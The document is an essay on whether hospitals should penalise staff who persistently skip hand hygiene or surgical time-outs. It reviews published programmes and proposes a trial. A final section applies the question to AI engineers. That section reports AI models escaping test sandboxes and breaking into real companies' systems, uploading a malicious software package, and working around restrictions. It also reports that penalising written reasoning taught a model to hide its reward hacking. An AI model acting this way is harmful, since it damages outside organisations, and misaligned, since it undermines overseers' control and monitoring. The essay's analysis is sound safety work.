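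A small consequence also needs less proof than a suspension, because imposing it by mistake does less harm. A doctor who complies 95% of the time would have about four of these talks a year, which is annoying but does not threaten her career. The hospital can keep suspension, with its repeated audits and formal hearing, for the few who keep breaking the rules despite the talks.

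## What happened at hospitals that imposed penalties

A few American hospitals already had meaningful penalties when Wachter and Pronovost wrote their article, though neither had come across one. Over the next decade, others tried fines, warnings and the threat of suspension. Most of those that published figures reported high or sharply rising hand hygiene compliance, and none reported suspending or dismissing anyone. It is hard to tell how much the penalties contributed to compliance.

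### Penalties before 2009

The Medical Center in Bowling Green, Kentucky, began its hand-hygiene programme in 2003. Rebecca Shadowen, the hospital's epidemiologist, persuaded its managers to back daily 15-minute observations of all staff, including doctors. Anyone who repeatedly failed to clean their hands moved up a series of steps: a correction on the spot, a computer-based lesson, a spoken warning, a written warning, and finally referral to the personnel department for discipline or dismissal.

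According to *JCAHO tip*, a newsletter article from about 2006, compliance had been between 98% and 100% for two years. Observers had recently caught one physician twice, and the department of medicine had counselled the physician. Shadowen said the department's chairman had counselled other doctors too, but "we have not had to go any further".

Donald Goldmann, who had written about personal accountability in 2006, was in the audience when Shadowen presented these results. He said he had never before heard anyone at that meeting propose punitive consequences for individuals, and he expected other hospitals to copy her. The idea therefore had an influential supporter three years before the *New England Journal* article. But the newsletter gives no figure for compliance before the programme, which it describes only as "abysmal", and does not explain whether staff could recognise the observers.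 Rates close to 100% are far above those that sensors have usually recorded when nobody was watching.

Novant Health, a hospital group, started a similar programme in 2005 after a baby died in an outbreak of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*. About a dozen earlier efforts to improve hand hygiene had failed. This time Novant hired full-time monitors, who immediately spoke to anyone who didn't clean their hands when required and then reported the lapse. A physician's lapse went into their credentialing file, the record a hospital keeps on a doctor's fitness to practise there. Other staff faced Novant's usual disciplinary steps if monitors caught them several times.

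Novant reported 98% hand-washing compliance and a 68% fall in its MRSA rate, according to *Boosting hand washing with monitors, feedback* (2009). The monitors worked mostly by day, and Jim Lederer, one of Novant's medical directors, acknowledged that staff might behave differently once they knew the monitors. The first monitors were licensed practical nurses, who found it hard to correct the more senior registered nurses, so Novant switched to registered nurses. It found that a talk with another physician worked better for physicians.

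*Violation Letter Added to the Success of a Hand Hygiene Improvement Program* (Chou, 2008) describes a third early programme, in which managers had to act on letters about staff who had not complied with hand hygiene rules. Compliance rose from 34% to more than 90% in two years. The letters seemed to be the main cause, but the programme also included other measures.

### Discipline for physicians only

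The University of Kentucky's hospital imposed escalating penalties on its physicians, up to suspension of their privileges. Nelson, Nelson and Evans (2010), in *Improved Hand Hygiene Compliance through the use of a Disciplinary Program*, compared the 11 months before the programme with its first five months. They presented the results in March 2010, so the programme must have been running by about the time Wachter and Pronovost's article appeared.

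Observers recorded whether people cleaned their hands when they entered and left a patient's room or bed space. Overall compliance rose from 72.6% to 82.6%, but the change varied widely among the three groups of staff.

| Group | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 53.8% | 74.4% | +20.6 |
| Ancillary staff | 77.8% | 88.8% | +11.0 |
| Nurses | 89.7% | 86.6% | −3.1 |

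This result is more informative than most of the others because the new penalties applied only to physicians, so nurses and ancillary staff provide a rough comparison. The programme added about 10 points if physicians would otherwise have improved as much as ancillary staff did, and about 24 if they would have declined as much as nurses did.

Neither comparison is very good. The nurses were already near 90% and had little room to improve. Nelson and colleagues suggest that ancillary staff were following the physicians' example. If so, the 10-point estimate is too low. But a general campaign or more attentive observers could have raised both groups' figures.

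The hospital also counted "never" violations, in which a physician cleaned his hands neither before nor after. These fell from an average of 22 a month before the programme to 3.6. The earlier average included one month with 80 violations, and the other ten months averaged about 16. A fall from 16 to 3.6 is still large, although it could partly reflect a change in how many physicians the observers watched.

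The hospital did not suspend anyone, even though its physicians were still missing about a quarter of their hand cleanings. Perhaps the threat changed the worst offenders, or perhaps the hospital was reluctant to carry it out. Compliance was still below the 90% goal, and Nelson and colleagues planned to publicise a list of violators next. Five months is too short to learn whether physicians would keep responding to a threat that the hospital had not carried out.

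### Fines during an outbreak in Pittsburgh

In January 2011, UPMC Presbyterian, a teaching hospital in Pittsburgh, found five intensive care patients with *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. It responded with some of the best-known penalties in the field. Relias Media's *UPMC's fines policy on hand hygiene* reproduces the rules:

- A fully qualified physician would pay $1,000. A second offence, or failure to pay within a week, would cost him his privileges.
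- A doctor in training would pay $250, go home immediately and face discipline from the head of the training programme.
- Other staff would go home immediately.

These penalties applied only to the care of patients with the resistant bacterium, and only to people who still didn't follow precautions after being asked or who wouldn't cooperate with the monitors. Because the policy punished only refusal, it was fairly safe for forgetful staff. A doctor who forgot to clean his hands could avoid the fine by cleaning them when the monitor reminded him.

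By June 2011 the hospital had not fined any physicians or sent any employees home, according to *No hand hygiene?* (2011). Carlene Muto, the hospital's medical director for infection control, told Hospital Infection Control & Prevention (2011) that "it was never really our intention to fine people".

New cases fell, but the hospital had also put blue tape above the doors of affected rooms, cleaned the rooms more thoroughly after patients left, tested other patients for the bacterium and held classes for staff. Monitors reminded people to clean their hands, and infection control staff took samples from workers' hands before and after cleaning to show them the difference. Any of these measures could have helped, and none of the accounts includes a compliance rate from before or after the fines.

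The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the rules worked. They took effect on 20 January, according to CBS News' *UPMC Presby Cracks Down On Hand Washing*, and Muto said the outbreak peaked in the third week of that month. Cases fall after an outbreak peaks whether or not the hospital's action works.

The five cases could have been partly bad luck. The units normally had two or three a month, and if cases occurred independently at an average of 2.5 a month, chance would produce five or more in about one month in nine. Muto described continuing clusters and suspected spread between patients, so this was probably a real outbreak, but the next few months would most likely have had fewer cases anyway.

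### From 70% to 99% in four months

UPMC Presbyterian started a broader programme called Just Culture in June 2012. Staff who failed to clean their hands received a warning, then faced disciplinary action if they kept failing to do so. The hospital promised not to hold staff responsible for failures of the system. According to Medical Xpress' *UPMC programs to improve hand hygiene reduced infections, increased compliance* (2014), compliance rose from 70% to 99% within four months and stayed almost perfect for the next two years.

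This is one of the largest and fastest improvements any hospital has reported. But in announcing it, the university did not say who observed the staff, how many hand cleanings they watched or how many people the hospital disciplined. The programme also included videos, posters, newsletter articles, spoken reminders and repeated training.

The starting figure also raises doubts about the earlier fines. Seventeen months after the hospital threatened doctors with a $1,000 penalty, staff still missed three in ten hand cleanings. The fines covered only certain patients, so they may never have affected behaviour elsewhere. Alternatively, they may have had a wider effect that wore off.

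Ashley Querry, who led the study, said that education could improve hand hygiene but that hospitals could sustain the gains only by making lax hygiene unacceptable. UPMC's figures cannot establish this, because the hospital continued the education along with the discipline. Some other hospitals have sustained large gains without threatening to suspend or dismiss individuals.

### Cards, meetings and three-dollar fines

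The published figures for Abington Memorial Hospital, near Philadelphia, come from before it imposed penalties, although it is often cited as an example of successful punishment. In December 2007, staff acting as secret observers recorded 31% compliance with hand hygiene rules. Education, more dispensers and graphic computer screensavers raised compliance to about 60%.

The chief of staff, John Kelly, then began telling colleagues about a 77-year-old patient who had caught MRSA during a knee replacement at Abington, almost certainly from a staff member's hands, and died after 20 operations and hospital stays. Hand-washing compliance was 88% by September 2009 but later settled at around 80%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital punishes poor hand-washing with a pink slip*.

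The hospital introduced a three-card rule only after that. Observers would give a card to anyone they saw miss a hand cleaning, and an employee with three cards would get a letter making his next reappointment conditional. Good performers would get cards for a prize raffle. The subheading of Steinriede's article *Pa. Hospital Threatens to Pink Slip Hand Hygiene Offenders* credits the rule with boosting compliance, but the rule was only just starting.

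The rule would also have been hard to apply. Abington's observers recorded 800 to 1,400 opportunities a month, so at 80% compliance they would have had to hand out 160 to 280 penalty cards a month. Within two years, many ordinary employees could have collected three. Neither article has figures from after the rule began.

Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, used milder consequences. Covert observers recorded hand-hygiene compliance of roughly 65% in 2010, and compliance was below 60% just before the hospital intervened. Leaders first improved access to hand sanitiser and met to plan the campaign. The hospital then held a "safety stand-down", an idea borrowed from the military, in which every department stopped non-essential work to discuss how to improve.

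After that, anyone observers caught failing to clean their hands had to meet the chief nursing officer or chief medical officer in person. A second offence meant another meeting, and a third put a note in the person's file. Heads of departments with compliance below 90% also had to explain themselves. Compliance rose to 94% and, with two exceptions, stayed above 90% for about three and a half years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Safety stand-down*.

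The people who ran the programme called it "relatively nonpunitive". A nurse who was sent to the chief medical officer might disagree, but nobody lost pay or privileges under these rules. The result suggests that a hospital may need no penalty beyond an unpleasant conversation with a senior leader. It also fits research on deterrence, which finds that the likelihood of a consequence matters more than its severity.

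By contrast, the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences began a policy in April 2019 that made dismissal the penalty for a seventh violation within 12 months. A sixth meant a week without pay, as in the 2009 proposal. The first three led only to feedback, a record in a database and coaching.

*How to incite the transformation to a culture of patient safety*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that compliance reached 90% in the first month of the hospital's policy. But the hospital had trained 8,000 people beforehand, and the article gives no earlier compliance rate. Gains from the hospital's earlier two-week campaigns had soon disappeared, so a good first month is weak evidence that this policy's gains would last.

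National Taiwan University Hospital provides much better data, but penalties were only a small part of its hand hygiene campaign. Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2011) followed the campaign in *Effectiveness and Limitations of Hand Hygiene Promotion on Decreasing Healthcare–Associated Infections*. The hospital put alcohol rub by every intensive care bed and between every two beds on ordinary wards. It also audited staff, gave units feedback and paid $160 for outstanding performance. In 2007, the last year of the study, it added a $3 fine for individuals who did not improve after a face-to-face talk.

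Hand-hygiene compliance rose from 43.3% in 2004 to 95.6% in 2007. The fine cannot explain improvements made before it was introduced, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many people paid it. Hand rub use rose closely in line with observed compliance, so the improvement was not limited to times when staff were being observed. However, the compliance figures cover only hand cleaning before and after touching a patient. When the hospital later checked all five moments when WHO says staff should clean their hands, compliance was about 60%.

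### What other hospitals achieved without suspensions

*Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence* (Talbot, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-stage campaign at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which later fired RaDonda Vaught. The campaign combined financial incentives, feedback and pressure on managers. From mid-2009, the hospital expanded its observations of hand hygiene and offered departments a refund on their malpractice insurance if the whole medical centre met its goals. Departments could get back at most 2.5% of the premium, or $250 for a physician whose premium was $10,000.

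In November 2010, Vanderbilt began asking observers to speak to anyone who failed to clean their hands. Vanderbilt called this a "cup of coffee" conversation, a polite and private talk about a single lapse. A ward with poor results got a confidential letter with its figures. If it did not improve, its leaders had to meet more senior managers. A ward that still resisted had to agree to a formal plan with consequences for failure.

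Overall compliance averaged 52% before the campaign, 75% in the first stage and 89% in the second. It stayed above 85% from January 2011 until the study ended in August 2012. These averages slightly exaggerate the improvement because only those for the two stages include outpatient clinics, where compliance was higher. Among inpatients, compliance rose from 52% to 67% and then 87%. Observers recorded 109,988 opportunities during the two stages.

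Vanderbilt's programme did include punishment. Some physicians and nurses faced individual interventions under the hospital's conduct policy, which Talbot and colleagues do not describe in detail. But the programme mostly put pressure on the people running each ward, as Pronovost had come to recommend. It continued after the study was published, as later guidance for clinic leaders from Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows.

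A surgical intensive care unit at Tufts Medical Center in Boston tried public ranking. The unit's secretary could see the doors of all ten rooms from her desk, and in 2012 she began recording whether doctors cleaned their hands as they went in and out. Each month, the hospital emailed the heads of the surgical and medical departments a list ranking them from best to worst.

Physicians' hand hygiene compliance rose from 65.1% in the first month to just over 91% in the ninth, according to Reich, Goodstein and colleagues (2015), in *Physician report cards and rankings yield long-lasting hand hygiene compliance exceeding 90%*. After the monthly emails stopped, compliance stayed above 90% in each of the next 24 months. Medical students also began reminding senior doctors to clean their hands.

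Reich and colleagues attribute part of this success to "public shame", although the lists named departments and not individuals. So doctors may still have had something to fear, even without a formal penalty. They also knew by then that the secretary was watching. The improvement continued without the emails in the two later years, but this doesn't show that it would have continued without the secretary.

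A California hospital offered its employees $1,200 each if the whole hospital met its hand hygiene target after 90 days. The physicians were not employees, so they could not receive the bonus. Instead, staff put the names of physicians with good hand hygiene on a wall, and the chief nursing officer sent physicians "love notes" containing either praise or a polite but firm reminder. Secret observers measured compliance.

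According to a Becker's Hospital Review summary of research by Susanna Gallani, employees improved faster during the 90 days but got worse after the bonus ended, while physicians improved more slowly and kept their gains. This suggests that the effects of peer pressure last longer than those of money. But the hospital did not assign people to the two groups at random, and physicians and other staff differ in many ways. A fine may also work differently from a bonus, because the hospital can leave the threat in place indefinitely without paying anyone.

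Other hospitals have made lasting gains with more conventional methods. Kirkland (2012) reported that hand hygiene compliance at the New Hampshire hospital reached 91% in the year after its three-year campaign of training, feedback and additional dispensers. Rhode Island Hospital raised compliance from 60% in 2008 to 89% in 2012 through education and improvements that involved engineers as well as clinicians, according to Infection Control Today.

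### Comparing the results

A ten-point rise means more at a hospital that starts at 85% than at one that starts at 40%. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of missed hand cleanings that disappeared:

Share of misses eliminated = 1 − (miss rate afterwards ÷ miss rate before)

| Programme | Harshest formal consequence | Compliance | Misses eliminated | Reported duration of the gain |
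|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPMC Presbyterian, 2012 | Disciplinary action | 70% → 99% | 97% | Two years |
| National Taiwan University Hospital | $3 fine, in the last year only | 43.3% → 95.6% | 92% | No later figures |
| Nationwide Children's | Note in the person's file | Under 60% → 94% | At least 85% | Three and a half years |
| New Hampshire hospital | None reported | 41% → 91% | 85% | One year |
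| Tufts, intensive care physicians | None | 65.1% → 91.2% | 75% | Two years |
| Vanderbilt, inpatients | Formal plan for the ward | 52% → 87% | 73% | 20 months |
| University of Kentucky, physicians | Suspension | 53.8% → 74.4% | 45% | Five months |

Hospitals can reach about 90% compliance without suspending anyone. The highest figures come from programmes with individual penalties, so penalties may help to eliminate the last few misses. But UPMC's 99% is the least well documented figure, and Taiwan's penalty was tiny and came late. The programme that threatened physicians with suspension eliminated the smallest share of misses, though it had the least time to work.

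Readers can't use this table to rank the hospitals' methods because the hospitals started from different compliance rates and observed compliance at different moments. The Kentucky and Tufts figures also cover only physicians, who usually comply less than nurses.

### Why before-and-after figures cannot isolate the penalty

The most obvious difficulty is that every programme with penalties also involved observation, and most added education or feedback. People clean their hands more often when somebody is watching, so a hospital that adds observers to enforce a penalty will probably record more hand cleaning even if nobody fears the penalty.

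Changes in measurement can also look like changes in behaviour. At Tufts, observers had recorded 77% compliance among the unit's physicians in 2011, based on only 206 observations that year. In the first month of the new system, the secretary recorded 65.1%. The earlier observers had probably seen an unrepresentative sample or influenced the people they watched, since physicians are unlikely to have become so much worse in a few months.

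Vanderbilt increased its observations from 105 a month to 3,665, and its observers began to reveal themselves by correcting people. Talbot and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made compliance look higher than it was. The first observers at Nationwide Children's were covert, but they were unlikely to stay secret for long because the people they reported were sent to see the chief medical officer.

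Hospitals also tend to act when things are unusually bad. Novant and UPMC acted after outbreaks, and Nationwide Children's after a rise in infections. Some improvement usually follows an exceptionally bad period, a tendency known as regression to the mean.

Finally, a hospital whose penalties fail has little reason to publish the results. Suppose 40 hospitals introduce a penalty that has no effect, and their compliance rates change for other reasons with a standard deviation of 8 points. If only the five with the largest increases publish, readers will see an average rise of about 13 points. Selective publication could not by itself explain a rise from 70% to 99%, but it could explain much of a smaller rise.

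Even hospitals with successful programmes may publish their results too early. An earlier campaign at Tufts ended with average compliance of 94%, and *A multifaceted approach to education, observation, and feedback* called the improvement "rapid and sustained". Reich and colleagues later wrote that the hospital had not sustained it and so needed a new approach. Abington's compliance had also fallen from 88% to about 80% within months. If either hospital had introduced a penalty when compliance was at its lowest, it might have credited the penalty with the next recovery.

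Recent research has done little to fill the gap. *Fostering hand disinfections in medical facilities*, an ethics paper published in September 2026, notes that the literature on digital monitoring rarely discusses disciplinary uses in detail. Its example of a punitive measure that had good results is a violation letter like those Chou described in 2008.

### Enforced time-outs

There is even less evidence about penalties for surgeons who refuse time-outs. In 2009, Rhode Island's health department ordered Rhode Island Hospital to install cameras in its operating rooms after a series of wrong-site operations. The order applied to the hospital and did not penalize individual surgeons. There seem to be no published figures on how often the hospital's surgeons performed time-outs properly before and after the order.

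Counting wrong-site operations would not settle whether the cameras worked. A hospital that averages one such operation every two years has about a 22% chance of having none in the next three years, even if nothing changes. If it installed cameras and then had none for three years, it could easily believe the cameras had solved the problem. It would learn more from reviewing a random sample of the recordings to see whether everyone had stopped and listened.

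### A trial that could isolate the penalty

To find out what a penalty adds, researchers would need to compare hospitals that differ only in whether they use one. They should randomize by hospital rather than by ward, because doctors move between wards and would hear about a colleague's suspension.

Both groups would get the same dispensers, training and number of observers. Doctors and nurses with poor audit results would get a letter with their figures and talk with their manager. In one group, the letter would also say that a second bad audit would lead to a hearing and possibly a week's suspension without pay. Hospitals in the other group would agree not to suspend anyone for poor hand hygiene during the trial.

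The researchers could measure success with sensors that count hand cleanings and opportunities for them around the clock, without recording names. They should not use the audits that decide who is suspended, because staff in the penalty group would have more reason to clean their hands when those observers were watching. Staff would still know which group their hospital was in, but the sensors would count the same way at every hospital.

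The number of hospitals needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a rough formula is:

Hospitals per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If factors other than the penalty make hospitals' changes in compliance vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, the trial needs about 16 hospitals per group to detect an eight-point benefit and 41 to detect a five-point one. Compliance is a more realistic measure than infections, because detecting a difference in infections would take many more hospitals. If changes in hospitals' infection rates had a standard deviation of 20%, detecting a 5% reduction would require about 256 hospitals per group.

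A randomised trial would be a big undertaking, and Chen and colleagues point out that even one large hospital is a difficult setting for one. But researchers have run comparable studies. Reich and colleagues cite one, covering more than 26,000 patients, that randomly assigned 20 American intensive care units to test whether staff should wear gloves and gowns for every patient contact.

A large hospital group could run a smaller version by introducing the policy at different hospitals at different times. UPMC had 21 hospitals in 2011. If it had started penalties at a random half of them a year before the rest, it could have detected an effect of about ten points under the same assumptions. That would have been enough to test whether penalties accounted for much of a rise like the one Presbyterian reported the following year.

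The trial should run for at least two years, because earlier gains faded at several of these hospitals. It should also record how many people qualified for suspension and how many the hospitals suspended. If 30 doctors qualified and none was suspended, the trial would have tested a threat that staff had good reason to disbelieve. The researchers should publish the results whatever they are.

They would also need to look for harm by tracking near-miss reports and asking staff whether they still expected fair treatment. They would need to measure delays in care too, because a penalty would not be a success if staff cleaned their hands more but patients had to wait for urgent treatment as a result. In 2017, the German trade union ver.di asked nursing staff to follow every hand hygiene rule strictly. *Fostering hand disinfections in medical facilities* reports that many hospitals abandoned the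 experiment within hours because they could not keep up with their patients.

The same design would work for time-outs. Hospitals in both groups would record operations and give surgeons feedback, but only one group would suspend those who kept refusing to pause. Reviewers who did not know which group a recording came from could judge whether the team had really stopped.

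## Whether the argument applies to AI engineers who skip safety procedures

AI companies also depend on their staff to follow safety procedures, and a skipped check can hurt people who have never dealt with the company. So Wachter and Pronovost's argument might apply as much to an engineer who keeps ignoring a check as to a surgeon who refuses to stop for one. But there seem to be no published figures on how often AI engineers skip safety procedures, and most failures that companies have disclosed seem to come from honest mistakes and weak processes.

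### The procedures

Before releasing a new model, large AI companies test whether it could help someone do serious harm and whether it behaves as intended. Google's Frontier Safety Framework is based on "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds meant to show when a model's abilities pose severe risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes testing by outsiders.

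Other safety procedures apply during training, long before a model is released. A model learns partly by practising in training environments, which set it tasks and score its attempts. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to cheat. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, software flags suspicious environments and a person decides whether each flag is justified. In the spring of 2026 the company rebuilt this review and required every repaired environment to pass it again before further use, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

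Tests of an AI model's hacking ability need isolation because the model's task is to break into computers. Companies run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with made-up targets. Under Anthropic's current rules, a sandbox for these tests has no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Companies also log what the model does so that staff or software can stop a test that goes wrong and investigators can work out what happened.

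### Engineers' shortcuts and executives' decisions

No AI company appears to have disclosed a case of an engineer who kept skipping a safety check after warnings. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, since companies rarely publish disciplinary matters and outsiders cannot see their records.

In the nearest published example, reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed flags on training environments as false alarms when the environments really were flawed. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A reviewer who dismissed flags without looking at them would be breaking a rule, but nothing Anthropic has published suggests that these reviewers were careless rather than mistaken. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working on more accurate flags.

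The better-documented lapses involve decisions made above the level of a single engineer. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied using the model but later confirmed that it had.

Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. One AI governance expert called the document "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke promises Google made to governments in 2024.

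Whether or not PauseAI is right, disciplining engineers would not have brought the document out any sooner. Parker and Davies base responsibility on foresight and control, and executives have more of both in such cases.

### Hacking tests with an open internet connection

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A later search found a fourth, from January.

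In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests.

In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it.

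On the published facts, the open connection was an error. Neither company knew about it until July, so nobody seems to have decided to run a hacking test online. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking internet access before the tests would have helped, but did not report that anyone had skipped a required step. A month later, it set out the rule about verifying every sandbox. The people involved would probably pass the substitution test, since staff at two specialist companies missed the same problem for about six months.

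This conclusion could change if new facts show that an engineer at either company noticed the connection and launched the tests anyway, which would be a violation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate. Anthropic has promised it wide access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

Anthropic responded by changing its systems. It stopped its hacking tests, built software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger sandboxes. It also asked outside testers to commit to new rules. The July report invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", the custom among software engineers of reviewing a failure without looking for a culprit. Part of the blame at issue was Irregular's, and Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The reports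 don't mention disciplining any individuals, though a company might keep that private.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its makers intend. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

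An engineer who launches a reckless model is not necessarily reckless himself, since he may not have known of the risk. But staff cannot count on such a model to stop when it reaches a real system, so isolation matters more. An engineer who has read the September report also has less excuse for skipping the check than one who launched the same test in January.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published four weeks later, describes less serious cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. The company again changed the system, by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

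### Training penalties in the wrong place

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that the model is cheating or plans to do harm. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out, so developers generally try to keep the reasoning away from the software that scores the model.

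Google reported an accident of this kind in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a training run mistakenly applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its cheating at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

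This was also an error, and a fairly harmless one, because the run was small and not part of any released model. Google used it to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The result gives little support to Dekker and Hugh's warning that penalties lead people to conceal violations, because a model in training is a poor guide to how an engineer or a nurse would respond. The penalty also applied to the model's own account of its conduct, which Wachter and Pronovost never proposed to punish.

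Anthropic made a similar mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring. The same fault affected two earlier models, and a separate fault had affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes for one of them.

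A repeated error is different from a persistent violation. Nobody has shown that any one engineer exposed the reasoning twice, let alone after a warning. Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training environments at the same time and that nobody was directly responsible for checking them all. If so, the fault lies mainly with whoever should have assigned that job after the first accident.

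Redwood estimates that a reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks of one person's time to set up. It also suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring software receives. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

If a fault affects 0.01% of samples, the chance of finding it is about 1%, and the inspector would need roughly 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. So a quick inspection would almost certainly have caught the more common fault, provided the inspector knew what to look for, but would probably have missed the rarer one.

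In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them, adding technical barriers against this accident. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for various faults. With faults that common, finding the person responsible for each would have been slow and done little to prevent more.

### An engineer who skips the isolation check

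None of these incidents involves the kind of person Wachter and Pronovost wanted to penalise. Suppose, though, that an AI company requires its engineers to confirm that a sandbox is offline before each hacking test. One engineer keeps launching tests without checking, because he wants results by morning and has never seen a sandbox with an open connection.

The safety problem is clearly important. The strength of the evidence is less obvious, because nobody has run a trial of isolation checks. But the mechanism is simple, since a model without an internet connection cannot attack a company online. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended. Checking the settings cannot guarantee safety, because OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment. But the check takes little time, so the engineer would lose little if it proved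 less useful than expected.

Some other AI safety procedures have weaker support. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and the company says that designing tests to predict a model's conduct in use is an open research problem. An engineer who refuses to run a required evaluation still deprives his managers of information. But his claim that the evaluation proves little is more plausible than the same claim would be about checking whether a cable is, in effect, unplugged.

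How easy the check is depends on the company. An engineer has little excuse for skipping a check that takes one command and two minutes. If he has to wait two days for a security team, he is closer to the nurse with a flat scanner battery. Anthropic's rules for outside testers also include a much slower precaution, in which the model itself tries at length to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins. A company that required all of this before every small test would encourage engineers to work around the rule.

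Besides how to run the command, training has to teach engineers that telling a model it has no internet access does not block the connection. The instructions in the 2026 tests stated that Claude had no internet access, and an engineer could easily mistake that for a safeguard. When another firm has built the sandbox, training also has to cover which firm checks it.

The rule must specify which tests it covers and who is responsible for each. Some tests legitimately need the internet, and Anthropic allows these if it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. Without a written procedure for exceptions, an engineer could sincerely believe that his test qualified for one.

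An AI company's biggest advantage over a hospital is in auditing. Its software can record every launch and whether a check came first, so it can calculate an engineer's compliance rate from all launches instead of 30 that somebody watched. This also avoids the problem of people behaving differently when an observer visits. But the software should record whether the sandbox was actually offline, since an engineer could log "check completed" without doing the check, just as a surgical team can tick a box on a checklist without doing the step.

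Near-certain detection also means that penalties can be small. For the doctor, an awkward talk equivalent to losing $25 averaged out to only 25 cents per missed hand cleaning, because so few misses were detected. For the engineer, the same talk would amount to the full $25 per skipped check if the company's records catch them all.

| | Cleaning hands | Checking isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it works | Infections fell as compliance rose at several hospitals | No trials, but a direct mechanism |
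| How managers learn of a miss | Observers or sensors | Launch records |
| What one miss can affect | Usually one patient | Possibly thousands of test runs |
| Who may be harmed | The hospital's patients | Outside companies and their customers |
| Whether equipment can prevent a miss | Rarely | Usually |

The engineer will probably not learn from experience that the check matters. In the July review, Claude broke into a real system in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, an engineer who launched 1,000 like these would have about a 96% chance of seeing no break-in. Four of the six attacked the same company, so the true odds are uncertain, but a long clean record would still be weak evidence that skipping the check is safe. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins before Anthropic contacted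 them, so the engineer might never hear about harm he had caused.

Under Marx's scheme, the engineer's conduct starts out as at-risk behaviour, and his manager should coach him. If he carries on after the company has shown him the incident reports and warned him in writing, he meets the definition of a persistent violator, and the 2009 argument seems to apply to him as much as to any doctor.

The last row of the table complicates this, because an AI company can program its launch system to refuse any test whose sandbox has not passed the check, whereas a hospital can't lock a patient's room until the doctor has cleaned his hands. Nobody can then skip the check through haste or forgetfulness. Anthropic is building similar controls for another problem, to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

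A company that relies on memory when it could use a lock has not fixed its system, as the argument requires before punishment. So it should respond to this engineer's first dozen skipped checks by building the lock. Suspending him before that would punish him for a gap that his managers could close in a few weeks.

### The systems view

Two works on AI safety imply that the company bears still more of the responsibility. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adapts seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, the engineer who defended the systems approach against Levitt. One is that operator error is a product of the environment, so reducing it means changing the environment. He also warns about hindsight bias, investigators' tendency to dwell on what an operator did wrong rather than on what made sense at the time.

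One of his examples is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on "Autopilot" failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. In its first statement, Tesla emphasised that drivers must stay attentive. Federal investigators found that both drivers had made errors, but also that the car's design had let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods.

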